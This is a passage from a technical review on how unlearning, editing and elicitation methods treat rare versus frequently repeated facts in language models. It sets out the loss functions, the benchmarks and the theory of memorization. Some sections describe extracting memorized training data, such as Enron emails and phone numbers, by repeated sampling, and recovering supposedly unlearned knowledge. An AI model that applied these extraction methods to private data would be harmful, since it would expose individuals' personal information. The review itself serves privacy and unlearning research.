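# Do safety interventions work differently on rare knowledge than on heavily repeated knowledge?

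## What rare knowledge is and what interventions do to it

Some facts appear far more often than others in the text a large language model learns from. An enormous number of web pages say that Paris is the capital of France, while a private person's phone number may appear on only one. A trained model can sometimes reproduce both. Developers have methods for removing a fact from a model, replacing it, and drawing out facts the model does not readily give, but researchers have tested these methods mostly on famous or made-up facts. If a method removes or changes a model's knowledge of the capital of France, will it do the same to the phone number?

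Requests to remove knowledge from a model will probably concern rare facts, such as a person's phone number. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, expect people to use the right to be forgotten (the legal right to have one's personal data deleted) only for documents that are rare in the training data, and they are optimistic that such facts can be removed without much harm to the rest of the model. Most methods, however, do not distinguish between rare and common facts. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, criticize existing approaches for treating the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada exactly like the phone number of the paper's first author.

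The imbalance between facts arises in pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge corpus scraped largely from the web. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. Nobody decides how often each fact should appear in the corpus. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the resulting distribution as a steep power law, in which a few items recur constantly while most appear infrequently and make up the "long tail". Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset.

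### Four ways to count a fact

"Rare" sounds like one property. Studies measure it in at least four ways, though, and the measurements can disagree.

The strictest count is the number of training documents that contain a given string, character for character. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) defines a string as *k*-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A city's zip code may have a large *k*, which makes it common knowledge, while a name and phone number found together in just a few documents have a small *k*. Counting exact copies works well for phone numbers, which can be written in only a few ways, but badly for most facts, because the same fact can be worded differently, as in "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital, Paris".

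A better count for facts would include every paraphrase. That number is hard to get for a real corpus, but experimenters can set it in an artificial one. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as another. They wrote the same birthdays and employers into freshly sampled sentence templates, so a fact could be repeated without repeating any particular sentence.

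For real corpora, researchers fall back on co-occurrence counts, the number of documents or passages that mention both the subject and the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents containing both, using entity-linking software to match words in a text to the people and places they refer to. Krishnan and colleagues searched Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models, for subject and answer within 200 tokens of each other. Neither procedure checks that the text states the fact, so the counts can include a travel article that mentions Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital. They can also miss a page that gives a phone number under "call me" without naming its owner nearby.

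When researchers outside the developer can't search the training data, they have to estimate how often a fact appears in it from a popularity proxy such as Wikipedia page views. A proxy is less direct than a count, and how well it tracks real counts has to be tested. Page views also measure the popularity of a subject rather than how common each fact about it is. Many people read Stephen King's page, but some of the details on it may appear almost nowhere else.

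All four measure the training data, well or badly. Whether the model has learned a fact well is a separate question, though papers often conflate the two. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), for example, defines long-tail statements as those to which a language model assigns low likelihood, so a statement can count as long-tail even if it appears often in the corpus.

On average, models learn frequent knowledge more reliably than rare knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of models on new documents and found that an entity's frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model ever acquired updated knowledge about it. For several low-frequency entities, no model ever did. But there are many exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) followed models through pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps. The models learned 8 percent of the facts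 they saw one to ten times in an interval, and forgot 5.2 percent of those they saw 1,000 times or more.

The rare facts that matter for privacy are the exceptions that a model has learned well. When a phone number appears once in the training data, there is nothing to remove unless the model can reproduce it. A proper test therefore needs facts that are rare in the data but well learned, and such facts are unusual almost by definition.

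### Memorization, unlearning, editing and elicitation

Memorization is a model's storing of specific training content. Extraction, getting the model to output that content, is one way to show it. Another is to compare models that saw a document with models that did not. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give the definition, known as counterfactual memorization, in symbols:

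$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \leftarrow A(D)}[M(f,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{f' \leftarrow A(D \setminus x)}[M(f',x)]$$

Here *A* is the training procedure, *D* the dataset, and *M* a measure of performance on document *x*, such as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The first term averages over models trained with *x*, the second over models trained without it. If *x* is the only page that lists a certain phone number, models trained without it can predict the digits no better than chance, so the difference is large. If *x* is one of many thousands of pages that give Paris as the capital of France, the difference for that fact is about zero, even though all the models predict it correctly.

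The same asymmetry affects unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and aims for a model that behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but is usually too expensive. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that pretraining Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, took over 184,000 GPU-hours, while its own unlearning procedure took about one. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private individual, mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, who wants her data removed from the model. The article is the forget set, so the target is clearly a model that behaves as if it had never trained on that article.

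The target is much less clear for a famous fact. A model retrained without any one document would still place the capital of France in Paris. To retrain a model that lacks the fact, someone would have to find every document that states or implies it, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, consider that search hopeless in practice. Maini and colleagues ask what it would even mean to forget a former US president. Studies that "unlearn" famous facts therefore tend to pursue a different goal, which *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) describes as making the knowledge non-extractable, so that relevant prompts no longer produce it but the rest of the model's knowledge stays. This goal is reasonable, but a model that meets it does not necessarily imitate a retrained one.

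Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduces ROME, a method that can make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle by making a small, calculated change to one layer. Edits can also alter knowledge that nobody meant to change, which is called collateral damage. In the paper's tests of other methods, two of the models edited to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. Unlearning causes collateral damage too.

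Elicitation, by contrast, tries to bring out what a model already knows through prompting, sampling or further training. It can be used both to attack the other interventions and to check them. For example, Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, but when they asked it for a list of famous fictional schools, it put Hogwarts first.

### The loss functions behind unlearning

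Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)]$$

Here *x* is a question or prompt, *y* is the answer, *θ* is the model's weights, and *λ* is the importance of preserving the retain set. The probability that the model answers *x* with *y* is $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

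Gradient ascent reverses training by minimizing the forget loss $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which falls as the answer becomes less likely. In its pure form it has no retain term, and the loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that if the right answer has probability *p*, the gradient on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Once the model has forgotten the answer, *p* is near zero and the gradient is near its maximum, so training keeps moving the weights away from where they started. In their experiments, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

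The same formula means that gradient ascent starts most weakly on the facts the model knows best. At *p* = 0.99, the push is a hundredth of its full strength. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are", where the original model gave almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". They argue that lowering the probability of "Ron" would take a great many steps, after which the model would output "Hermione" instead.

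Gradient difference adds the retain term to gradient ascent:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$$

with *L* the average training loss on each set. The retain set holds the model in place to some extent, but the forget term still has no floor.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, supplies one. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected ones:

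$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + r^\beta\right)$$

Here *r* is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before unlearning, and *β* is a setting that the experimenter chooses. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1 for every item and shrinks towards 0 as the answer's probability falls below its starting value, so the updates weaken automatically. As *β* goes to 0, the weight approaches 1 whatever the answer's probability, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

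The weight depends only on how far an answer has fallen relative to its own starting point, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, see a flaw in that. Take *β* = 1 and two answers, a strongly memorized one that has dropped from probability 0.9 to 0.09 and a weakly memorized one that has dropped from 0.01 to 0.001. NPO now gives both the same weight, about 0.18, although the model is still ninety times as likely to produce the strongly memorized answer. Fan and colleagues propose SimNPO, which drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length |*y*| in tokens:

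$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\, \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

The margin *γ* is normally zero. For one-token answers, the two items in the example now get weights of about 0.17 and 0.002, so the intervention acts mainly on the knowledge that remains.

Fan and colleagues tested the argument in an artificial setting. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on random sequences from a retain group and one of two forget groups, so that it memorized one forget group and never saw the other. They then unlearned both forget groups. NPO treated the two more unequally than SimNPO did. NPO also did badly on the strongly memorized items in TOFU. Readers should be cautious about treating this as a result on frequency, because TOFU's training recipe shows the model every question-answer pair the same number of times. The number of passes therefore can't explain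 why the model memorized some items more strongly than others.

Refusal training takes a milder course and teaches the model a new response:

$$\ell_{\text{refusal}} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{"I don't know"}\,|\,x)$$

Maini and colleagues use a hundred variants of the refusal phrase and add a retain term to the loss. This loss doesn't act directly on the old answer, which becomes less likely after the trained questions because the refusal replaces it. Whether the old answer also becomes less likely in other contexts depends on how the training generalizes.

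Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the model's answers alone and works on its internal representations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), better known for its test of hazardous knowledge, introduced the approach. In the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives, the full loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \right\|^2$$

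The vector $h_\theta(x)$ is the representation of text *x* at a chosen layer, and *u* is a fixed random direction. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains that the coefficient *c* sets the size to which the method scales the representation. The second term keeps representations of harmless text where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls RMU one of the most widely used unlearning methods and says that it collapses all the forget-set text to a single point. The target is the same whether the text contains a common textbook fact or a detail from one obscure article.

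None of these losses depends directly on how often a fact appeared in the pretraining data. Frequency can affect the outcome only through what the model learned in pretraining, such as how probable an answer is before the intervention and how many different prompts lead to it.

### What the usual test sets contain

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. The people it asks a model to forget are all invented; real authors appear only in questions that check for collateral damage. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors who do not exist, after assigning each author attributes such as a birthplace, a genre and the parents' professions. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs, or full passes, and then tried to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Fine-tuning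 raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces in order, from 0.36 to 0.98. (A score of 0.36 on people who do not exist is a useful warning about ROUGE: some of the overlap comes free.)

TOFU's design is very useful because the experimenters know where every fact came from and can fine-tune a comparison model that never saw the forget set. They intend the fictitious authors to stand in for private individuals with one Wikipedia article each. But a model may see such an article only once, in the middle of a vast corpus. It sees the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors five times at the end of training, in the same question-and-answer form that the test uses, until it recites the answers almost word for word.

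*PULSE* (2025) makes a related objection, that TOFU and similar benchmarks test only knowledge from fine-tuning, while knowledge from pretraining may be significantly harder or easier to unlearn. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster than pretraining knowledge during unlearning, in models that process images as well as text. Text-only models may behave differently, but if they don't, good results on TOFU overstate how well a method works on the pretraining facts that TOFU is supposed to represent.

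The Harry Potter test is at the other extreme. Eldan and Russinovich used 2.1 million tokens of the books and another million of synthetic discussion and wiki-like entries. Their method belongs to none of the families above. It trains the model to continue passages from the books as a model that had never read them might, using a dictionary that turns "Hogwarts" into "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" into "Skyball". They then tried to elicit leftover knowledge with 300 prompts. They point out that Harry Potter has a pronounced presence in the training data of many models and that the books' distinctive names may have made the job easier, but a phone number has neither that presence nor distinctive names.

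RWKU tests unlearning on famous real people. Jin and colleagues started from a ranking of the most famous people of all time and kept the 200 with the most Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 wrote questions from their Wikipedia pages, and the experimenters kept only the questions that LLaMA3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly. The final set has 13,131 probes of the knowledge to be removed, more than half of them adversarial, and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge that should survive. Both the choice of popular people and the filtering of questions favour common knowledge. Jin and colleagues intended this because they wanted targets that many models would have learned about. They also measured memorization of low-popularity Wikipedia pages for comparison and found it weaker, but they did not make those pages unlearning targets.

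The last two sets come from research on editing and on reading comprehension, but unlearning researchers now use them too. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) tests its method on 50 facts at a time from each. CounterFact holds 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects, each pairing a true answer with a false one for an editor to insert. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traces its contents to ParaRel, an earlier set of paraphrased factual prompts, and to Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The records contain only 749 distinct objects, so the same answers recur often. This is typical of facts about countries, languages and professions, but not of phone numbers, where almost every answer is unique. Models also don't reliably know the facts in CounterFact. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22 percent of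 cases.

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, goes back to Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, who built it to train systems that read an answer off a given sentence. They matched Wikidata relations such as "spouse" or "educated at" with the subject's own Wikipedia article, took the first sentence containing both subject and answer, and had crowd workers write question templates. The result covers 120 relations and over 30 million examples. Editing researchers use a small slice of it; the one in the ROME experiments has 10,000 records.

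Every fact in zsRE had to have an entry in Wikidata and a sentence in an encyclopedia. Some of its subjects are surely obscure, but most private facts would not meet that requirement. The records also lack repetition counts. Krishnan and colleagues added counts from Dolma and sorted the facts into high, medium and low groups, which is about as close as these sets come to a sample of rare pretraining facts. However, they used only the 100 low-group facts with the highest counts.

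## What theory predicts

The usual test sets contain very few facts that are both rare and well learned, so expectations about such facts must come partly from theory. Theorists have explained why models memorize single examples, how much they can store, and why they make facts up. This work isn't about unlearning, but it helps show what there is to remove. A short gradient calculation then predicts which facts unlearning should remove slowly.

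### Why a good learner memorizes single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on long-tailed data, an accurate learner must memorize single odd examples, even though this looks like the overfitting that learning algorithms are supposed to avoid. He studies classification, where the learner predicts a label for each item. The items come from many subpopulations, such as species of bird photographed from different angles. The learner isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation and can't infer the label of one from the labels of the others.

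Suppose a dataset has *n* examples and one subpopulation appears in it exactly once. That subpopulation may make up about 1/*n* of all data, in which case similar examples will turn up again and memorizing the label will help to label them correctly. Or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur, in which case memorizing the label is useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner can only be accurate on the useful ones by memorizing the outliers too.

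Feldman proves that each single example the learner fails to fit adds at least this much to its expected error:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here *α* is the frequency of an item, so *τ*₁ is the average frequency of items that have appeared exactly once in *n* draws. He considers a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 examples, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17 percent of the examples appear once, and getting one of these wrong adds about 0.47/*n* to a learner's error. A learner that guesses all of their labels from ten options adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15 percent in this case.

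The argument requires many items with frequencies near 1/*n*. Feldman shows that if every item is either much more common than that or much rarer, *τ*₁ is negligible, even when many items appear only once in the dataset. This makes the theory harder to apply to private facts. New text will probably mention a small town again, but most people's phone numbers are closer to the much rarer items. If the theory applies to phone numbers at all, a model memorizes one because it can't distinguish it from a useful fact. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether results of this kind carry over to typical datasets.

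The theorem also implies that failing to fit a single example lowers accuracy by only about 1/(2*n*), while failing to fit all of them lowers it substantially. This supports Maini and colleagues' optimism about removing individual private facts, provided that the removal damages nothing else. It also suggests that differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one training example can affect the model, will reduce accuracy most on rare cases.

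The counterfactual memorization introduced earlier derives from Feldman's definition of memorization, which uses a leave-one-out score. An example's score is the drop in the probability of its recorded label when the learner trains without that example. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replaced the label's probability with the model's accuracy on a document's tokens, and found that documents with many near-copies generally score low.

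Suppose a legal notice appears on 1,000 web pages and a model recites it perfectly. If an experimenter leaves one page out of the training data, the model still trains on the other 999 and recites the notice just as well, so each page scores about zero. If the experimenter leaves out all 1,000, the model stops reciting the notice. A low score means that no single copy is responsible for what the model has stored, but the model may still have stored the text very well.

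### How much room rare facts get

Unlike Feldman's learner, real models have limited memory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that the amount of factual knowledge a model can hold depends on repetition. They invented between ten thousand and ten million people, gave each random attributes such as a birth date, university and employer, and trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, or adjustable weights.

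Because the details are random, a model can learn them only by storing them, and the experimenters can calculate how much there is to store. Each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The model's loss on the details shows how many bits it has learned in total, and dividing that total by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio.

With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best stored at least 1 bit per parameter. Facts about a million people, including their names, take up roughly 55 million bits. At these rates, they would fill a model of about 27 million parameters after 1,000 exposures, or one of about 55 million after 100.

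An exposure in these experiments usually restates a fact in new wording, because the experimenters drew new sentence templates each time. Repeating one fixed biography 1,000 times lowered capacity only slightly. But Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found that a model trained on such uniform text can memorize the wording and still be unable to answer questions about it. The same could happen with any private fact that the web states in only one way.

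One would therefore expect rare facts to lose out when space is short. A further experiment suggests that even rarer facts can crowd out moderately rare ones, while heavily repeated facts do not. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never appeared. The models learned almost nothing about these people, yet their capacity for the useful facts, which still had 100 exposures each, fell by a factor of up to 20. When the filler instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, capacity didn't fall at all.

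These results apply only loosely to a phone number that appears on a single web page. Allen-Zhu and Li describe knowledge with 100 exposures as rare, but the phone number has only one. They included facts with about one exposure or fewer only as filler. The capacity ratio is also an upper limit. Models with spare capacity learned their facts almost perfectly, so "1 bit per parameter" doesn't mean that a model half-learns each rare fact.

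The measurements also provide little evidence about removing knowledge. The paper mentions a preliminary experiment in which stripping the last layer from a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. If full models do pack facts together that tightly, unlearning a fact might damage more of the other knowledge in them than in less full models, whether that fact is rare or common.

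### What single mentions say about errors

A model may also give a wrong answer about an obscure person because it never saw the right one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that this would happen even to a model with unlimited capacity and error-free training data. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it produces statements about as often as its probabilities warrant. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

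The argument starts from an estimate that I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample whose kind appears only once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about a fifth of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. A calibrated model has to give such unseen statements about a fifth of its probability. Nearly all the possible ones are false, and the model cannot tell which are true.

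Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With probability at least 99 percent, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, and *δ* measures miscalibration. The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*.

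Suppose that the training data contain 100 million birthday statements. One million celebrities account for 80 million of them, and 20 million other people have one each. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 0.20. (Dividing by the number of distinct people instead would wrongly give 0.95.) With 364 possible wrong dates, the second term is about 0.005. The third is about 0.015, and *δ* is zero for a calibrated model. If people appear in the questions as often as they do in the training data, the model must therefore get at least 18 percent of birthday questions wrong. With only one million statements in the same proportions, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower bound drops below 8 percent.

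The number of facts seen only once indicates how much the model hasn't seen. The model could remember all 20 million single-mention birthdays and still make all the errors the bound requires, because about a fifth of the questions would concern people it had never seen. If it guessed a date for each of those, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

A base model, meaning one with no training after pretraining, will often name a date when asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data. So if unlearning is supposed to imitate a model trained without the fact, a confident wrong date can be a good result.

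The argument's weak point is its reliance on calibration. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that a model can avoid them by saying "I don't know". Later training often makes models less calibrated anyway. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid errors, because under similar assumptions a model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will almost certainly put some on false ones. Both papers assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but this doesn't hold for real facts. A surname, for example, gives some clue to a person's nationality. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship between single mentions and errors and found that the exact coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data, so the 18 percent is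 best read as an illustration.

### How hard unlearning pushes

Gradient ascent starts weakly on facts that the model knows well, as the previous section mentioned. The reason takes two lines of calculus. A model gives every token *i* a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a one-token answer *y*, this means that $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and so

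$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \;\; (i \ne y)$$

Gradient ascent lowers $\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the answer, so it pushes the answer's logit down in proportion to $1 - p_y$. The push is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and seventy times as strong, 0.70, at a probability of 0.30. *CE-U* (2025) gives the same formula and treats it as a defect of gradient ascent. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the likeliest alternatives gain most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

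NPO's initial gradient is the same as gradient ascent's. NPO multiplies gradient ascent's gradient by a weight that depends on the current model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. These models are identical before the first step, so the weight is $2\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta / 2\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta = 1$ for any *β* and *p*.

If models are more confident about frequent facts, then both methods should begin more slowly on frequent facts than on rare ones. They can still succeed, because the push grows as *p* falls. In a toy model with only two possible answers, where each step moves the logits by a tenth of the push, lowering the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.10 takes about eight steps. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.10 takes about 530 steps, and about 510 of those are needed to reach 0.50. After that, the probability falls as fast as it would for any other answer.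 An experimenter who stopped both runs after 100 steps would conclude that the well-known fact resists unlearning, even though more steps would have lowered its probability just as far.

The optimizer also complicates this prediction. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the NPO paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that the variant they use, AdamW, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If every fact in the forget set starts at a probability of 0.99, Adam should therefore largely make up for the weak push. It can't do so if the forget set mixes facts at 0.99 with facts at 0.30, because it rescales their combined gradient, which the less certain facts still dominate. A retain loss can outweigh the weak push in the same way.

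The formula also doesn't apply to every unlearning method. Refusal training raises the probability of "I don't know", and by the second derivative above, this lowers the old answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so it initially pushes harder on a fact at 0.99 than on one at 0.30. RMU doesn't use the answer's probability. Several newer losses deliberately reverse the pattern. *CE-U* and *CALIBURN* (2026) push hardest on confident tokens, while *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) penalizes the gap between logits, which keeps growing after the probability has levelled off near 1. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, and finds that one version of a divergence loss keeps pushing on memorized predictions while another stalls.

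The biggest gap in the argument is that it leaves out repetition count. The calculation is based on the model's confidence, so a phone number that the model recites with probability 0.99 gets the same weak push as the capital of France. It applies to frequency only to the extent that confidence and frequency are correlated, and they aren't for the rare facts that matter most for privacy.

Two other theories link unlearning to memorization more directly, but they make opposite predictions. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that examples with high leave-one-out scores are harder to unlearn, because they are often atypical examples that models learn late and after many updates. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues that memorized examples are easier to unlearn, because a network that has memorized its examples is in an unstable solution and can easily leave it with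 further training. In a small experiment with 50 training examples, half of them to be forgotten, the conditions that produced memorization also produced high loss on the forget set after unlearning. In a larger test, adding more noise to the inputs increased memorization, and the forget loss then rose faster. Neither theory is specifically about how often a fact appears in the training text, but a well-learned phone number from a single page would have a very high leave-one-out score, so the theories disagree about whether it would be harder or easier to unlearn.

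### Predictions that experiments can test

Some predictions concern learning. As the number of copies of a text rises, the model should recite it more reliably, while each copy's leave-one-out score should fall. Adding many other rare facts to the training data should hurt the model's recall of a moderately rare fact more than adding the same amount of text about famous facts. If a base model has enough capacity, most of its invented answers should be about facts it never saw, and far fewer about facts it saw once.

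For unlearning, Krishnan and colleagues tested the hypothesis that frequent facts are harder to remove, and their results support it. The gradient argument makes more specific predictions, which could show whether it is the right explanation:

- Frequent and rare facts that start at the same probability should fall at the same rate under gradient ascent or NPO. If the frequent ones still fall more slowly, something other than the size of the initial push is protecting them.
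- The gap should shrink with more training steps. It should also shrink under Adam when the forget set contains only facts with similar starting probabilities.
- A loss that pushes hardest on confident answers should narrow the gap or reverse it.

Testing the two theories about memorized examples requires a different comparison. Experimenters would take facts that the model knows equally well, some from a single document and some from many, and count the unlearning steps needed to remove each. The single-document facts should take more steps if high leave-one-out scores make unlearning harder, and fewer if memorized solutions are unstable.

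## Memorization and the number of repetitions

Researchers have confirmed in real corpora that, as predicted, models recite repeated text more reliably and each copy's leave-one-out score falls with repetition. Early studies counted how often each text already occurred, which left some doubt about whether repetition itself was the cause. More recent experiments remove much of that doubt by inserting texts into the training data a chosen number of times.

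### Looking up the counts

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurement of how repetition affects memorization in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. They gave a model a passage from the Pile and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. The model used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token. Because a random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any heavily repeated text, they grouped sequences by number of copies, up to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group.

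The share of sequences that the models completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models did recite some text that had only a few copies, but rarely. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it, and the largest model completed 33 percent of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after 450 tokens. Guessing explains few of these completions, because a GPT-2 model trained on different data completed only about 6 percent of the same sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

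Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so a model fails this test if it ranks the right token second at a single point. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example. A model with 12 billion parameters completed 36 tokens of a passage correctly, ranked the 37th second, and never got back on track. When it sampled its tokens at random from the 40 likeliest instead, it had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

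$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

so 14 attempts would be enough for a 90 percent chance of extracting that passage.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but the rate reached 9.04 percent with enough attempts. The same model almost never produced emails it hadn't seen, even with a great many attempts, so luck explains little of the increase. Hayes and colleagues also tested phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile. The more often a number occurred, the more the greedy test underestimated the extraction rate, so Carlini and colleagues' curve may be too shallow. Rarely listed numbers can still be at risk, because an attacker who can check a number by dialling it needs only one success.

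In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction about leave-one-out scores. Retraining a model for every omitted document would have taken too much compute, so for each of three datasets they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and the other 300 did not. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles that had near-copies, the score fell as the number of near-copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. As with the legal notice in the previous section, leaving out one copy usually leaves others in. If an article has nine near-copies, a model that didn't train on the article has only about a 7.5 percent chance (0.75 to the ninth power) of missing all nine too.

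These scores show how much a model depends on a unique document, but not what it learns from a single exposure. The models were trained for 60 epochs, so they trained on even a unique article 60 times. Large models usually train on most of their pretraining text far fewer times.

Larger models also recite more of the text that occurs rarely. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sequences that the Pythia models reproduce into text with at least six copies, text that follows an obvious pattern, and everything else. The last group made up 4.49 percent of what the smallest model had memorized and 11.34 percent of what the largest had. But much of the natural-language text in this group was legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized small variations in translation or numbering between versions of common texts.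 Such a passage is rare if only exact matches are counted, although the model may have seen nearly the same words many times.

### Inserting texts at random

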